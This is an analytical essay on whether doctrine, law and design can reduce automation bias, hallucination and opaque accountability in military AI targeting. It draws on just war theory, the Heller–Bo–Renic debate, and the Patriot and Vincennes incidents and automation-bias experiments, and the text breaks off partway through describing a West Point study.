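# Can Doctrine, Law and Design Mitigate Automation Bias, Opaque Accountability and Hallucination in Military AI?

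## Just War rules and how AI enters targeting

The Just War tradition is a body of moral thought on when states may start a war (*jus ad bellum*), how they may fight it (*jus in bello*), and how they should end it and handle its aftermath (*jus post bellum*). It sits between pacifism, which rejects all war, and the view that war has no moral limits. Over the past decade, militaries have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) in war, above all in choosing targets, and several writers in the tradition object to this.

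The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* describes a long-running dispute in just war theory between traditionalists and revisionists. Traditionalists, such as Michael Walzer in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), defend rules close to the existing law of armed conflict. Revisionists reject much of the moral reasoning behind those rules, and argue for instance that soldiers fighting for a wrongful aim can act rightly only by laying down their weapons. But most revisionists would leave the law roughly as it stands, for practical reasons, so people who disagree about the moral basis of the rules can still judge an air strike by them.

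### Four rules

The requirement of a reasonable prospect of success applies to the decision to go to war. A government should not start a war that is unlikely to achieve its aims, however just its grievance. For example, a small state should not send its army on a rescue if the army would be destroyed in a day without saving anyone.

The other three rules apply to each attack. Distinction (philosophers often write "discrimination") requires fighters to tell military objectives from civilians and to aim only at military objectives. A crew may fire on an ammunition truck but not on the bread van behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack whose foreseen but unintended harm is out of proportion to the military advantage, such as bringing down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof. Precaution requires fighters to do everything feasible to verify a target and to spare civilians.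 Staff with a three-year-old photograph of an arms depot must get a newer one if they can. Philosophers usually list necessity instead of precaution, a closely related rule that requires fighters to use the least harmful means feasible.

Commanders have to apply all these rules based on what they believe to be true, before they know how an attack will turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplest method for handling this uncertainty is to weigh expected harm, which is the sum of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, or E(H) = Σ pᵢhᵢ. Suppose an analyst is 95 percent sure that a house is empty, and ten people will die if it is not. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. If the evidence justifies only 70 percent confidence, the figure is 3. A commander might reasonably accept 0.5 and refuse 3, so overconfidence can make a forbidden strike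 look permissible.

*The ethics of war* (Frowe, 2021) lists three main concerns of justice after war: restraining the victors' wrongdoing, helping reconstruction and securing a lasting peace. Justice after war also covers reparations and punishment, which both require somebody to establish who did what.

### From intelligence to assessment

Militaries organise targeting differently, but it usually runs in a cycle. The outline below treats verification, strike and assessment as separate stages. It draws on an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, as relayed in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

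1. Intelligence. A commander asks for options. Analysts use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database that can hold thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
2. Nomination. Staff put forward a particular building, vehicle or person, and a specialist known as a weaponeer matches it with an available munition.
3. Verification. Analysts check that the target is what the nominators think it is, and that this is still true.
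4. Legal advice. A lawyer tells the commander what follows from striking it.
5. Approval. The commander accepts or rejects the target, and planners turn the accepted ones into orders for particular units.
6. Strike. A unit carries out the order.
7. Assessment. Analysts judge the damage, and their findings feed the next list.

A mistake at the start can pass through every later stage, because the lawyer and the commander mostly work from the analysts' file. The Pentagon knew this long before it used language models. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page manual on selecting and validating targets, in which the Joint Chiefs warned that careless work could do the United States strategic damage.

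Militaries have long used computers to support decisions. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows fixed rules, and the same input always produces the same output. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how an input leads to an output.

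Image recognition came first. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to sort through drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. This kind of software marks objects in images, which helps most with intelligence at the start of the targeting cycle and can also help with damage assessment at the end.

Data fusion, the merging of many sources into one picture, supports more stages of the targeting process. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into a single view of the battlefield. Military staff use it to find targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage after a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it replaced "eight or nine systems" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). CSET,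 a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a demonstration in which 20 people in an American corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent budget programme in March 2026.

Language models were added last, and accounts of their role conflict. Anthropic's model Claude joined Maven in late 2024. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One, again following Joshi, describes Claude as an add-on that helped other modules work together and made the system easier to operate, but did not itself recommend targets. Hallucination is a risk in either role, because a model that ranks targets can put a false entry at the top of the list, and a model that only answers an officer's questions can misreport what the database contains. Anthropic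 has since lost its military work after refusing to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon has turned to OpenAI and other companies.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that gives a human decision-maker information or recommendations, such as a ranked list of targets. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have not agreed on an international definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the American definition, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, depends on what the human operator does, not on how advanced the technology is. A fairly simple drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it can therefore count as an autonomous weapon, while a far more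 capable language model does not, as long as a person picks the target and orders the attack.

Diplomats and scholars spent years on autonomous weapons and much less time on advisory software, which Nadibaidze and colleagues think may be more influential. They are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, which in some cases the software appears to weaken.

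The boundary is becoming harder to maintain. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting that the Pentagon approved an unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026. Under the earlier procedures, a human operator started every action; under the new doctrine, AI would start some steps while a human supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The military also wants faster targeting. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports on a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

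In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande conclude that the definition should cover software as well as munitions. They argue that a program meets the directive's test if it can select targets and direct weapons at them without an operator, and they expect such programs soon. Under their proposal, not every advisory tool would count as a weapon, because the test would still be whether a person intervenes.

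Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses before Congress that September doubted that human approval was enough to secure control. Both could be right, because a person can make the final decision and add almost nothing to it.

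### Three defects, three remedies and an invented strike

Critics say military AI has three defects. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Hallucination occurs when a generative model produces plausible statements that its sources or the facts do not support. Opaque accountability means nobody can find out why a system or an organisation produced a harmful result, so nobody clearly answers for it.

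Defenders of military AI offer three remedies: doctrine, law and design. A military can use its doctrine, meaning its directives, procedures, training and rules of engagement, to tell staff how to check a machine's output. International law requires attackers to verify targets and requires commanders to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Engineers can design systems to make errors rarer or easier to spot, for instance by linking each statement to its source.

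A hypothetical strike shows how these defects compound. An air staff asks a language model to summarise eleven reports on a compound at the edge of a town. Two reports mention trucks, and one, four years old, mentions rockets. The summary includes the words "rocket storage confirmed this month", which no report supports. The officer on duty has read sixty such summaries since morning without finding a fault, and passes this one on without opening the reports. The lawyer weighs the likely civilian deaths against the value of a rocket store. The commander approves the strike, and the missile hits a seed warehouse, killing nineteen people.

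Investigators then try to work out whose error it was. The officer used a tool that the command had cleared for the job. The lawyer relied on the officer, and the commander relied on both. The vendor's engineers point to the manual's instruction to check summaries against the sources. Nobody saved the query or noted which version of the model answered it.

The false sentence would have done no harm if the officer had opened the reports. The lawyer may have reasoned well about proportionality, but from a false premise. Nobody can correct the failure because nobody can reconstruct it, so the staff will probably keep trusting the summaries.

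A reviewer's trust in the system can greatly change how many wrong targets get through. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system nominates 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of the errors lets 2 through, while one who has come to trust the system and catches only two in ten lets 16 through, even though the system is just as accurate. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days.

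Something like the first half of the invented story happened in the spring of 2026, during that war. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report, circulated across the US military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and AI had helped to produce it. American forces came close to boarding the ship. Their account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which also states that an analyst had misidentified the cargo. On this account, both the analyst and the AI tool contributed to the error.

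### What the two sides dispute

One side holds that these are faults in current practice. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Fecteau, a lieutenant colonel who works with AI, concedes that operators may end up validating a model's logic when they should be challenging it. He would change doctrine so that human judgement takes precedence over the machine's recommendation. Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend practical guidance and training, and international standards that could include binding law. CSET is more optimistic about the tools. It concludes from case studies of ammunition supply and air sortie planning that AI could let militaries do such work faster and with fewer people while preserving quality and human judgement, provided that they deal with the new risks.

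The other side holds that some of the faults are inherent in the practice and would remain even with better tools and stricter procedures. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, makes this argument about the decision to go to war. He grants that humans have a dismal record of making that decision. Leaders have overestimated their chances and fought out of revenge or fear, and in 2022 many experts expected Russia to overrun Ukraine quickly. Some of his objections concern present technology, including biased data and hallucination. His deeper objection is that success in war has no common measure. For Ukraine it might mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and the odds differ for each. A system asked about Libya in 2011 would have correctly predicted a swift NATO victory, but its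 users might still have given no thought to the country's collapse afterwards. In Vietnam, American leaders counted enemy dead and misjudged the enemy's will to fight. Renic fears that AI will make leaders focus even more on what they can measure, and a more accurate system would not necessarily prevent that.

His argument does not automatically apply to targeting, because whether a building stores rockets has a factual answer, unlike the question of what victory means. A version based on speed does fit. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, technology may end up driving human decisions, however tight the guardrails. Speed is also much of what the military wants from these systems, and Cooper praised them for turning hours or days of work into seconds. Defenders can reply that staff who save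 hours collating data may use them for verification, but critics doubt that a military at war will choose to do so.

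## What would count as mitigation

If a military spent the hours saved by its software on verification and its wrongful strikes fell by a third, the software's defenders would call that mitigation. Some critics would accept the figure but still object, because the number of wrongful strikes was never their main concern. People in this debate judge mitigation by at least four standards, often without saying which one they are using.

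Under an elimination standard, the defect must be gone. Under a comparative standard, the system must err less than the humans it replaces. Under a duty standard, its errors must fall below what a fighter's duties permit, however badly humans do the same job. Under a judgement standard, a person must exercise real judgement over an attack, whatever the system's error rate.

Mitigation means only making a defect rarer or less harmful. Elimination is a stricter standard that no one applies to rifles or soldiers, but it makes sense for narrow tasks. A fixed-rule program that calculates an aircraft's range cannot hallucinate, so a military that keeps language models out of fuel planning has eliminated hallucination there.

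Lawyers might prefer the duty standard, but nobody has agreed on a number for it. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), the legal scholar Marta Bo asks whether a weapon becomes inherently indiscriminate at a 50 percent error rate or at 70 percent, and finds wide disagreement. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* warns against treating reliability as a simple measure. Software that recognises tanks well in open desert may do badly in a farming town full of tractors, and overlooking a tank is a different error from hitting a tractor. An error rate also can't show whether staff took the precautions they should have. If a fresh photograph would have shown a family in the house, and the staff had time to get one, they failed in their duty even if they make fewer mistakes than anyone else in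 the army.

Most of the philosophical quarrel is between people who hold the comparative standard and people who hold the judgement standard.

### The comparative argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave an early version of this argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller built a long article around it, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Both were writing about weapons that select targets themselves, though Heller later extended the reasoning to advisory software. The argument is roughly as follows.

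1. Soldiers in combat often misjudge because of fear, anger, exhaustion and bias, and training does little to correct this.
2. When they kill civilians by honest mistake, courts usually punish nobody.
3. Machines feel no fear or anger, and they are getting better at recognising targets, so they could come to make fewer such mistakes.
4. What matters morally is that fewer people die or suffer wrongly.
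5. So a military may use a machine wherever it would follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would.

Heller has plenty of evidence for the first premise. Researchers who put elite American troops through simulated combat, with little sleep and extreme weather, found mental deficits larger than those from alcohol intoxication. In another experiment, anxious police officers shot almost one in five surrendering suspects, nearly twice the rate of calmer officers. American cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Experience may not help much, since veteran officers showed the same biases as trainees in a simulation of air defence at sea. Heller also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and studies for the American and Canadian militaries in which researchers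 were pessimistic about training people out of their biases.

Much of this concerns people who are firing weapons themselves. A targeting officer in an operations room may be tired and hurried but is usually not under fire, so the evidence on fear applies poorly to decision support. The evidence on bias applies better. Heller attributes the attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital to two errors that a person can make at a desk: ignoring how common something is, and favouring evidence for what one already believes.

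The second premise is mostly a point of law. A soldier who attacks an ambulance in the sincere belief that it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent, because war crimes require intent, knowledge or at least awareness of the risk. Heller infers that wrongful deaths for which nobody is held accountable are a reason to reject autonomous weapons only if the weapons cause more such deaths than soldiers do.

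On the third premise, Arkin wrote that robots "can be designed without emotions that cloud their judgment". He proposed storing the laws of war in the robot's long-term memory, which nobody could change without two-key permission. Heller adds that such a robot would refuse an order to attack people it had identified as civilians, whereas soldiers often obey such orders.

Several critics dispute that removing emotion helps. *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, describes emotions as indispensable to moral reasoning and self-control. *War criminality* (2022), by the campaign group Article 36, disputes that emotionless machines would solve the problem of war crimes. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) revives the mathematician Norbert Wiener's worry that handing killing to technical systems would make it more dispassionate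 and therefore more frequent. These critics have a point. A machine without rage cannot commit an atrocity out of rage, but governments have also killed civilians calmly and on purpose, and a government planning to do so would have no reason to install Arkin's safeguards.

Heller's evidence about machines was weaker than his evidence about people. He cited a Chinese company's software that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 percent accuracy, and a product for spotting hidden weapons with "nearly 95%" certainty. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) traced both figures to company material, the second to a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. Software has improved since, but a commander can infer little from that second figure about how well such a product would work in a town under fire.

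In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) expects machines to outperform soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. A state that wants to use such a weapon would have to prove, for each kind of situation, that it outperforms soldiers. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) takes no position on whether these weapons can outperform humans.

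The fourth premise is moral, and even some opponents of autonomous weapons accept much of it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Heller quotes, calls such weapons evil in themselves, yet grants that the case for deploying them would be strong if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops. Heller goes further and argues that the law would then require their use, because attackers must take constant care to spare civilians.

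### Bo's reply

Bo agrees that human decision-making is flawed, but she objects that Heller compares the wrong things. Most militaries combine people and software, so targeting errors usually have both human and technical causes. Engineers and data labellers build their own assumptions into a system, such as that someone who often changes phone numbers is probably a combatant. The system's output then shapes what an officer notices and chooses. An investigator would often have no sensible way to classify a wrongful strike as either "human error" or "machine error".

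She also raises objections that would apply even to a weapon working alone. Statistics on human error in targeting are lacking, so there is no benchmark for judging the machine. A test gives an accuracy rate for one sample of data, but war keeps producing situations outside that sample. Distinction and proportionality also require judgements about context, which an accuracy score for recognising objects doesn't measure.

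Heller answers most of this by arguing that the same problems apply to people. Armies cannot train soldiers for every situation either, he says, and machines can at least train without rest. For the missing benchmark, he points to laboratory studies and to extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. This evidence works for infantry but not for a targeting staff, whose mistakes have little to do with marksmanship.

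Heller concedes that Bo has asked the right question about teams that combine people and software, and says that only evidence can settle whether the software helps or hampers the people using it. He argues that automation bias is a problem only when the machine's advice is wrong. When the advice is right, the danger is that an officer will overrule it. He concludes that people should supervise only the machines that cannot be trusted.

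This is too simple for decision support, because a real system is right about most targets and wrong about some. If it is right 98 times in 100, an officer has good reason to trust it in general but still needs to find the two mistakes. That looks difficult, because Heller's own 2023 article cites research showing that people check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, and that neither expertise nor warnings cure the habit. For autonomous weapons, he therefore wants people to decide before a battle, with time to think, what the weapon may attack and whether it is good enough. He calls this "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Advisory software still has the officer approving targets one by one under time pressure, the position Heller considers least reliable.

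A fair test of advisory software would compare a staff that uses it with a similar staff that does not. It would have to count total harm as well as the error rate, because software lets a staff nominate far more targets. Suppose a staff nominates 100 targets a week by hand and gets 5 wrong, but with software nominates 1,000 and gets 20 wrong. The error rate falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, but the number of wrongful strikes quadruples. The extra lawful strikes might shorten the war and save lives overall, as defenders could argue, but a low error rate does not establish that strategic claim.

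Bo and Heller also disagree about accountability. Heller treats the existing lack of punishment for honest mistakes as the baseline. Bo replies that people created that baseline and can change it. The law mainly criminalises intended harm, governments have shown little will to pursue unintended harm, and officials assume that some mistakes are inevitable. She cites work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan describing how everyone in a targeting process can blame someone else. The targeteer can blame the commander for pressing for a low casualty estimate, and the commander can blame the intelligence. AI adds more people to that chain. Bo expects criminal law to turn towards failures of supervision and risks that users and developers could have foreseen, though she notes that no court has yet tried such a case.

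Heller's 2025 reply does not address this part of Bo's argument. She seems right that a bad baseline is a poor test. If courts almost never punish mistaken strikes, a military could meet Heller's condition with a system that nobody can investigate, because nobody investigated before.

### The argument from judgement

Renic, Schwarz and the international relations scholar Toni Erskine object to a problem that better accuracy would not fix. Some of their work is about using AI in the decision to go to war and some is about using it in targeting, but both support a common argument.

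1. To act justly in war, somebody has to weigh an attack as well as get the facts right. They have to consider what the killing means and whether the aim is worth it.
2. Nobody can reduce that weighing to things a machine can measure.
3. People who receive a steady flow of finished recommendations stop weighing and start approving.
4. More accurate recommendations do not reverse this, and may make it worse.
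5. So AI can make war less just even when its outputs are accurate.

Schwarz and Renic defend the first two steps. They argue that the law of war and much of the Just War tradition developed around human agents known to be fallible, and presuppose someone who understands what it is to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. A machine can match a target to a description without this understanding. They do not claim that soldiers are good, or even mostly good.

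For the third step, they cite Bloomberg's report that an operator using Project Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Renic also points to action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, usually dive even when they would do better to stand still. An interface that keeps presenting options for action could strengthen this tendency in someone deciding whether to use force.

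In a 2024 article on AI and decisions to wage war, which Renic quotes, Erskine describes a "decision-support system that allows us to shrug off responsibility for consequential decisions". Renic applies the phrase to just war theory when people treat it as a checklist. A commander can avoid responsibility by pointing to a paper form, but a computer's score is a better excuse because it arrives in seconds and is usually right.

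Heller's research on complacency unexpectedly supports the fourth step, because it suggests that people will scrutinize a more accurate system less. His critics agree, but they would slow the process down, while he would remove the officer from the moment of attack. Renic recommends leaving time for political, legal and moral argument, and testing systems to find the points at which users lose the inclination to reason or the ability to intervene.

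### Objections to it

Renic concedes that people have usually deliberated badly about war, which raises the question of why deliberation is worth preserving. He replies that machines may improve the answers to the questions leaders ask while discouraging them from asking better ones. Like his point about the meaning of victory, this fits the decision to go to war better than a routine strike on a rocket launcher. Leaders without AI have often failed to ask good questions too, so Renic needs evidence that AI makes this worse. He offers historical analogies and reasons to expect this effect, but no measurements.

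Heller objects that the law calls for less judgement than his critics suppose. It mostly relies on things an attacker can see, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag. Soldiers do not need to know whether a man in uniform wants to fight. Heller accepts that some cases need human understanding, such as when two boys point toy guns at a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. But he argues that this understanding helps only if the soldier manages to use it, and he asks the reader to imagine that soldier terrified, after 36 hours without sleep, having just seen a friend die.

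This argument is good for recognising combatants but weaker for proportionality, where someone has to weigh a military gain against civilian lives. Heller admits that proportionality judgements are harder for machines and argues that they are so subjective that humans make them badly too, but this does not show that nobody should make them.

He also points to older weapons. Since the 1960s navies have used a torpedo that seeks out any submarine within its range, and artillery crews have long fired at areas without knowing who is there. He argues that if deliberation over each target were essential, armed forces would have been acting wrongly for decades. Schwarz and Renic reply that these weapons work within narrow limits, and that a human who understands the act remains in control. Their reply is more convincing for a torpedo in open water than for a barrage on a village. A critic can also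 accept the comparison and conclude that some of the old practices were wrong.

The hardest objection to putting judgement first is that anyone who does so must be willing to let more civilians die for it. Heller asks whether it matters to a dead civilian that the error was of a human kind. He presses Schwarz and Renic to say whether they think human judgement leads to fewer wrongful deaths or matters regardless of the deaths. The first view is a prediction, and they should change their minds if it fails. If they hold the second, they should say how many deaths they would accept. Their article contains both views, and they do not give a number.

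### Two units

Two hypothetical units each carry out 200 strikes in the same month, in similar towns, with the same military results. In the first unit, officers approve whatever the software recommends, and the strikes kill 20 civilians. In the second, officers argue over every target, ask for more photographs and sometimes refuse approval, and the strikes kill 30 civilians.

Neither unit meets the elimination standard. The approving unit is better by the comparative standard, and the ten people alive because of it are a strong reason to accept that ranking. Only the deliberating unit meets the judgement standard.

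Both units may fail the duty standard. If the approving officers could have saved five more people by looking at photographs they already had, they did not take every feasible precaution. The deliberating officers also fell short if they had access to the same software and refused to consult it. An officer who took precaution seriously would use the software and then check its output. The comparison leaves out a third unit that does both, which a military with enough time and staff could choose.

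When officers cannot deliberate without more people dying, the number of additional deaths matters. If deliberation led to 21 deaths instead of 20, many people would still prefer officers who understand what they are doing. But if it led to 200, deliberation would be very hard to defend to the families of the other 180. So judgement probably has some value of its own, but not enough to outweigh large differences in deaths.

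One month may also be too short a trial. Suppose that in the second month the enemy begins moving families in army trucks. The software keeps recommending the trucks as targets and the approving officers keep approving them, but the deliberating officers notice the children. Their habit of arguing, which led to ten more deaths in the first month, might prevent a hundred in the second. This is Renic's case for slack, and people who care only about the number of deaths can accept it too. But anger after an ambush might also corrupt the deliberating unit's judgement without affecting the software. Anyone applying the comparative standard therefore needs results from changing conditions.

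### What each standard allows

The three defects fare differently under the four standards.

| Standard | Automation bias | Hallucination | Opaque accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Fails while anyone ever over-relies on the system | Achievable by keeping generative models out of a task | Fails while any wrongful strike remains unexplained |
| Comparative | Mitigated if staff with the software make fewer wrongful strikes than staff without it | Mitigated if the model misstates sources less often than analysts do | Mitigated if no more strikes go unanswered for than before |
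| Duty | Mitigated if reviewers make every feasible check | Mitigated if staff verify the statements an attack depends on | Mitigated if investigators can establish who did what and whether they met their duties |
| Judgement | Mitigated only if officers weigh the attack themselves | A more accurate model helps with the facts but does not suffice | Mitigated if an identifiable person can give their own reasons for the attack |

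Hallucination is the easiest to mitigate under the first three standards, because someone can check a sentence against its source. The choice of standard matters most for opaque accountability. A military could meet the comparative standard while leaving most mistaken strikes unexplained, and Bo rejects Heller's baseline for this reason.

An officer who always defers to a nearly perfect system may be relying on it about as much as its accuracy warrants, and so show little or no automation bias. Renic and Schwarz would still object that nobody had weighed whether to kill. Their objection is therefore partly about a fourth defect, the loss of judgement, which a military could leave unaddressed even while reducing automation bias, opaque accountability and hallucination.

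## Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Even an officer who approves only half of a system's recommendations shows a lot of automation bias if those recommendations are no better than guesses.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of the bias, errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the software labels a school bus as a missile launcher, and the analyst nominates it as a target. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software gives no warning that a building became a clinic last year, and the analyst misses the change because they have stopped looking up every building. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing appears on the screen for the analyst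 to question.

### Trust, aversion and obedience

Relying heavily on a machine can be justified, and operators can do so while still monitoring it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual also requires them to monitor the launch closely.

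Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when that advice is right or more reliable than the alternative. For example, an analyst might overrule a correct warning about children in a house because the same software was wrong about a truck the week before. One person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion on the same day.

People may also follow a bad recommendation because they are obeying orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that a military's standing procedures might tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If staff comply and kill the wrong people, the cause lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and warning staff about automation bias would do little good.

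Hindsight makes automation bias hard to judge. Suppose software identifies a certain kind of target correctly 95 times in 100, and an analyst working alone does so 80 times. If the analyst has no way to check further, following the software is the better policy, even though it leads to five errors in every 100 cases. Those errors count as automation bias only if the analyst could have caught them, for instance by checking a photograph already on file.

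### Patriot and Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where the sky was more crowded and it was much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was pleased with Patriot's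 performance against Iraqi Scud missiles and came to rely on that mode. By 2002, its official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence. Commanders then had crews put their launchers on standby so that someone could check before the system fired. A few days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for crews to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18.

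These shootdowns are only partly examples of automation bias, though writers often cite them as such. The officer in the F-18 case either did not know or forgot what the system would do next, which is different from trusting it too much. Much of the excessive trust was the Army's. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters, but Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

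An operator who distrusted the system might not have done much better. According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. The electronic system for telling friend from foe also worked very poorly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required human approval, and an operator confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track.

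The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war, by the US Army Research Laboratory's count. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage, and the Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. The automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew 41,000 aircraft sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged.

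On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar, correctly showed the airliner climbing. But the crew concluded that it was a fighter descending to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, and the captain ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

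Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected the system's output and substituted their own judgement. Reports from the time suggest a mistake rather than a deliberate rejection. Time's *Blaming men not machines* attributed the disaster to overwrought sailors who misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain. Investigators faulted one officer for not verifying that information adequately, as the Los Angeles Times also reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The crew had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, which may have led them to see one in the data.

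Whichever description is right, the passengers would probably have lived if the Vincennes crew had paid more attention to their machine, while the Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot operators had trusted theirs less. A general rule to be more suspicious of machines would not have helped the Vincennes crew. Both groups of operators lacked calibration, meaning confidence that matches the machine's actual accuracy.

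### Nine thousand civilians

Accidents show how reliance on automation can go wrong, but not how often it does. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers mainly measured how often participants did so.

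People who knew little about AI and had seldom used it changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as mild aversion to AI among novices, automation bias in the middle group, and better balance among people who know a lot. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

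The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is a proper use of the machine. A separate analysis gives the study's interpretation some support. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error, as opposed to introducing one, rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. The far end of the curve also depends on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a background index from 0 to 1, and only 25 participants fully answered both quiz questions about AI.

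The researchers told some participants that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" and others that it was still in training. The better description made people more likely to change their answers, but by less than two percentage points.

### The West Point study

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are training to become Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

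Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some features were partly or completely hidden. After each answer, they received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random. Combining these three factors produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

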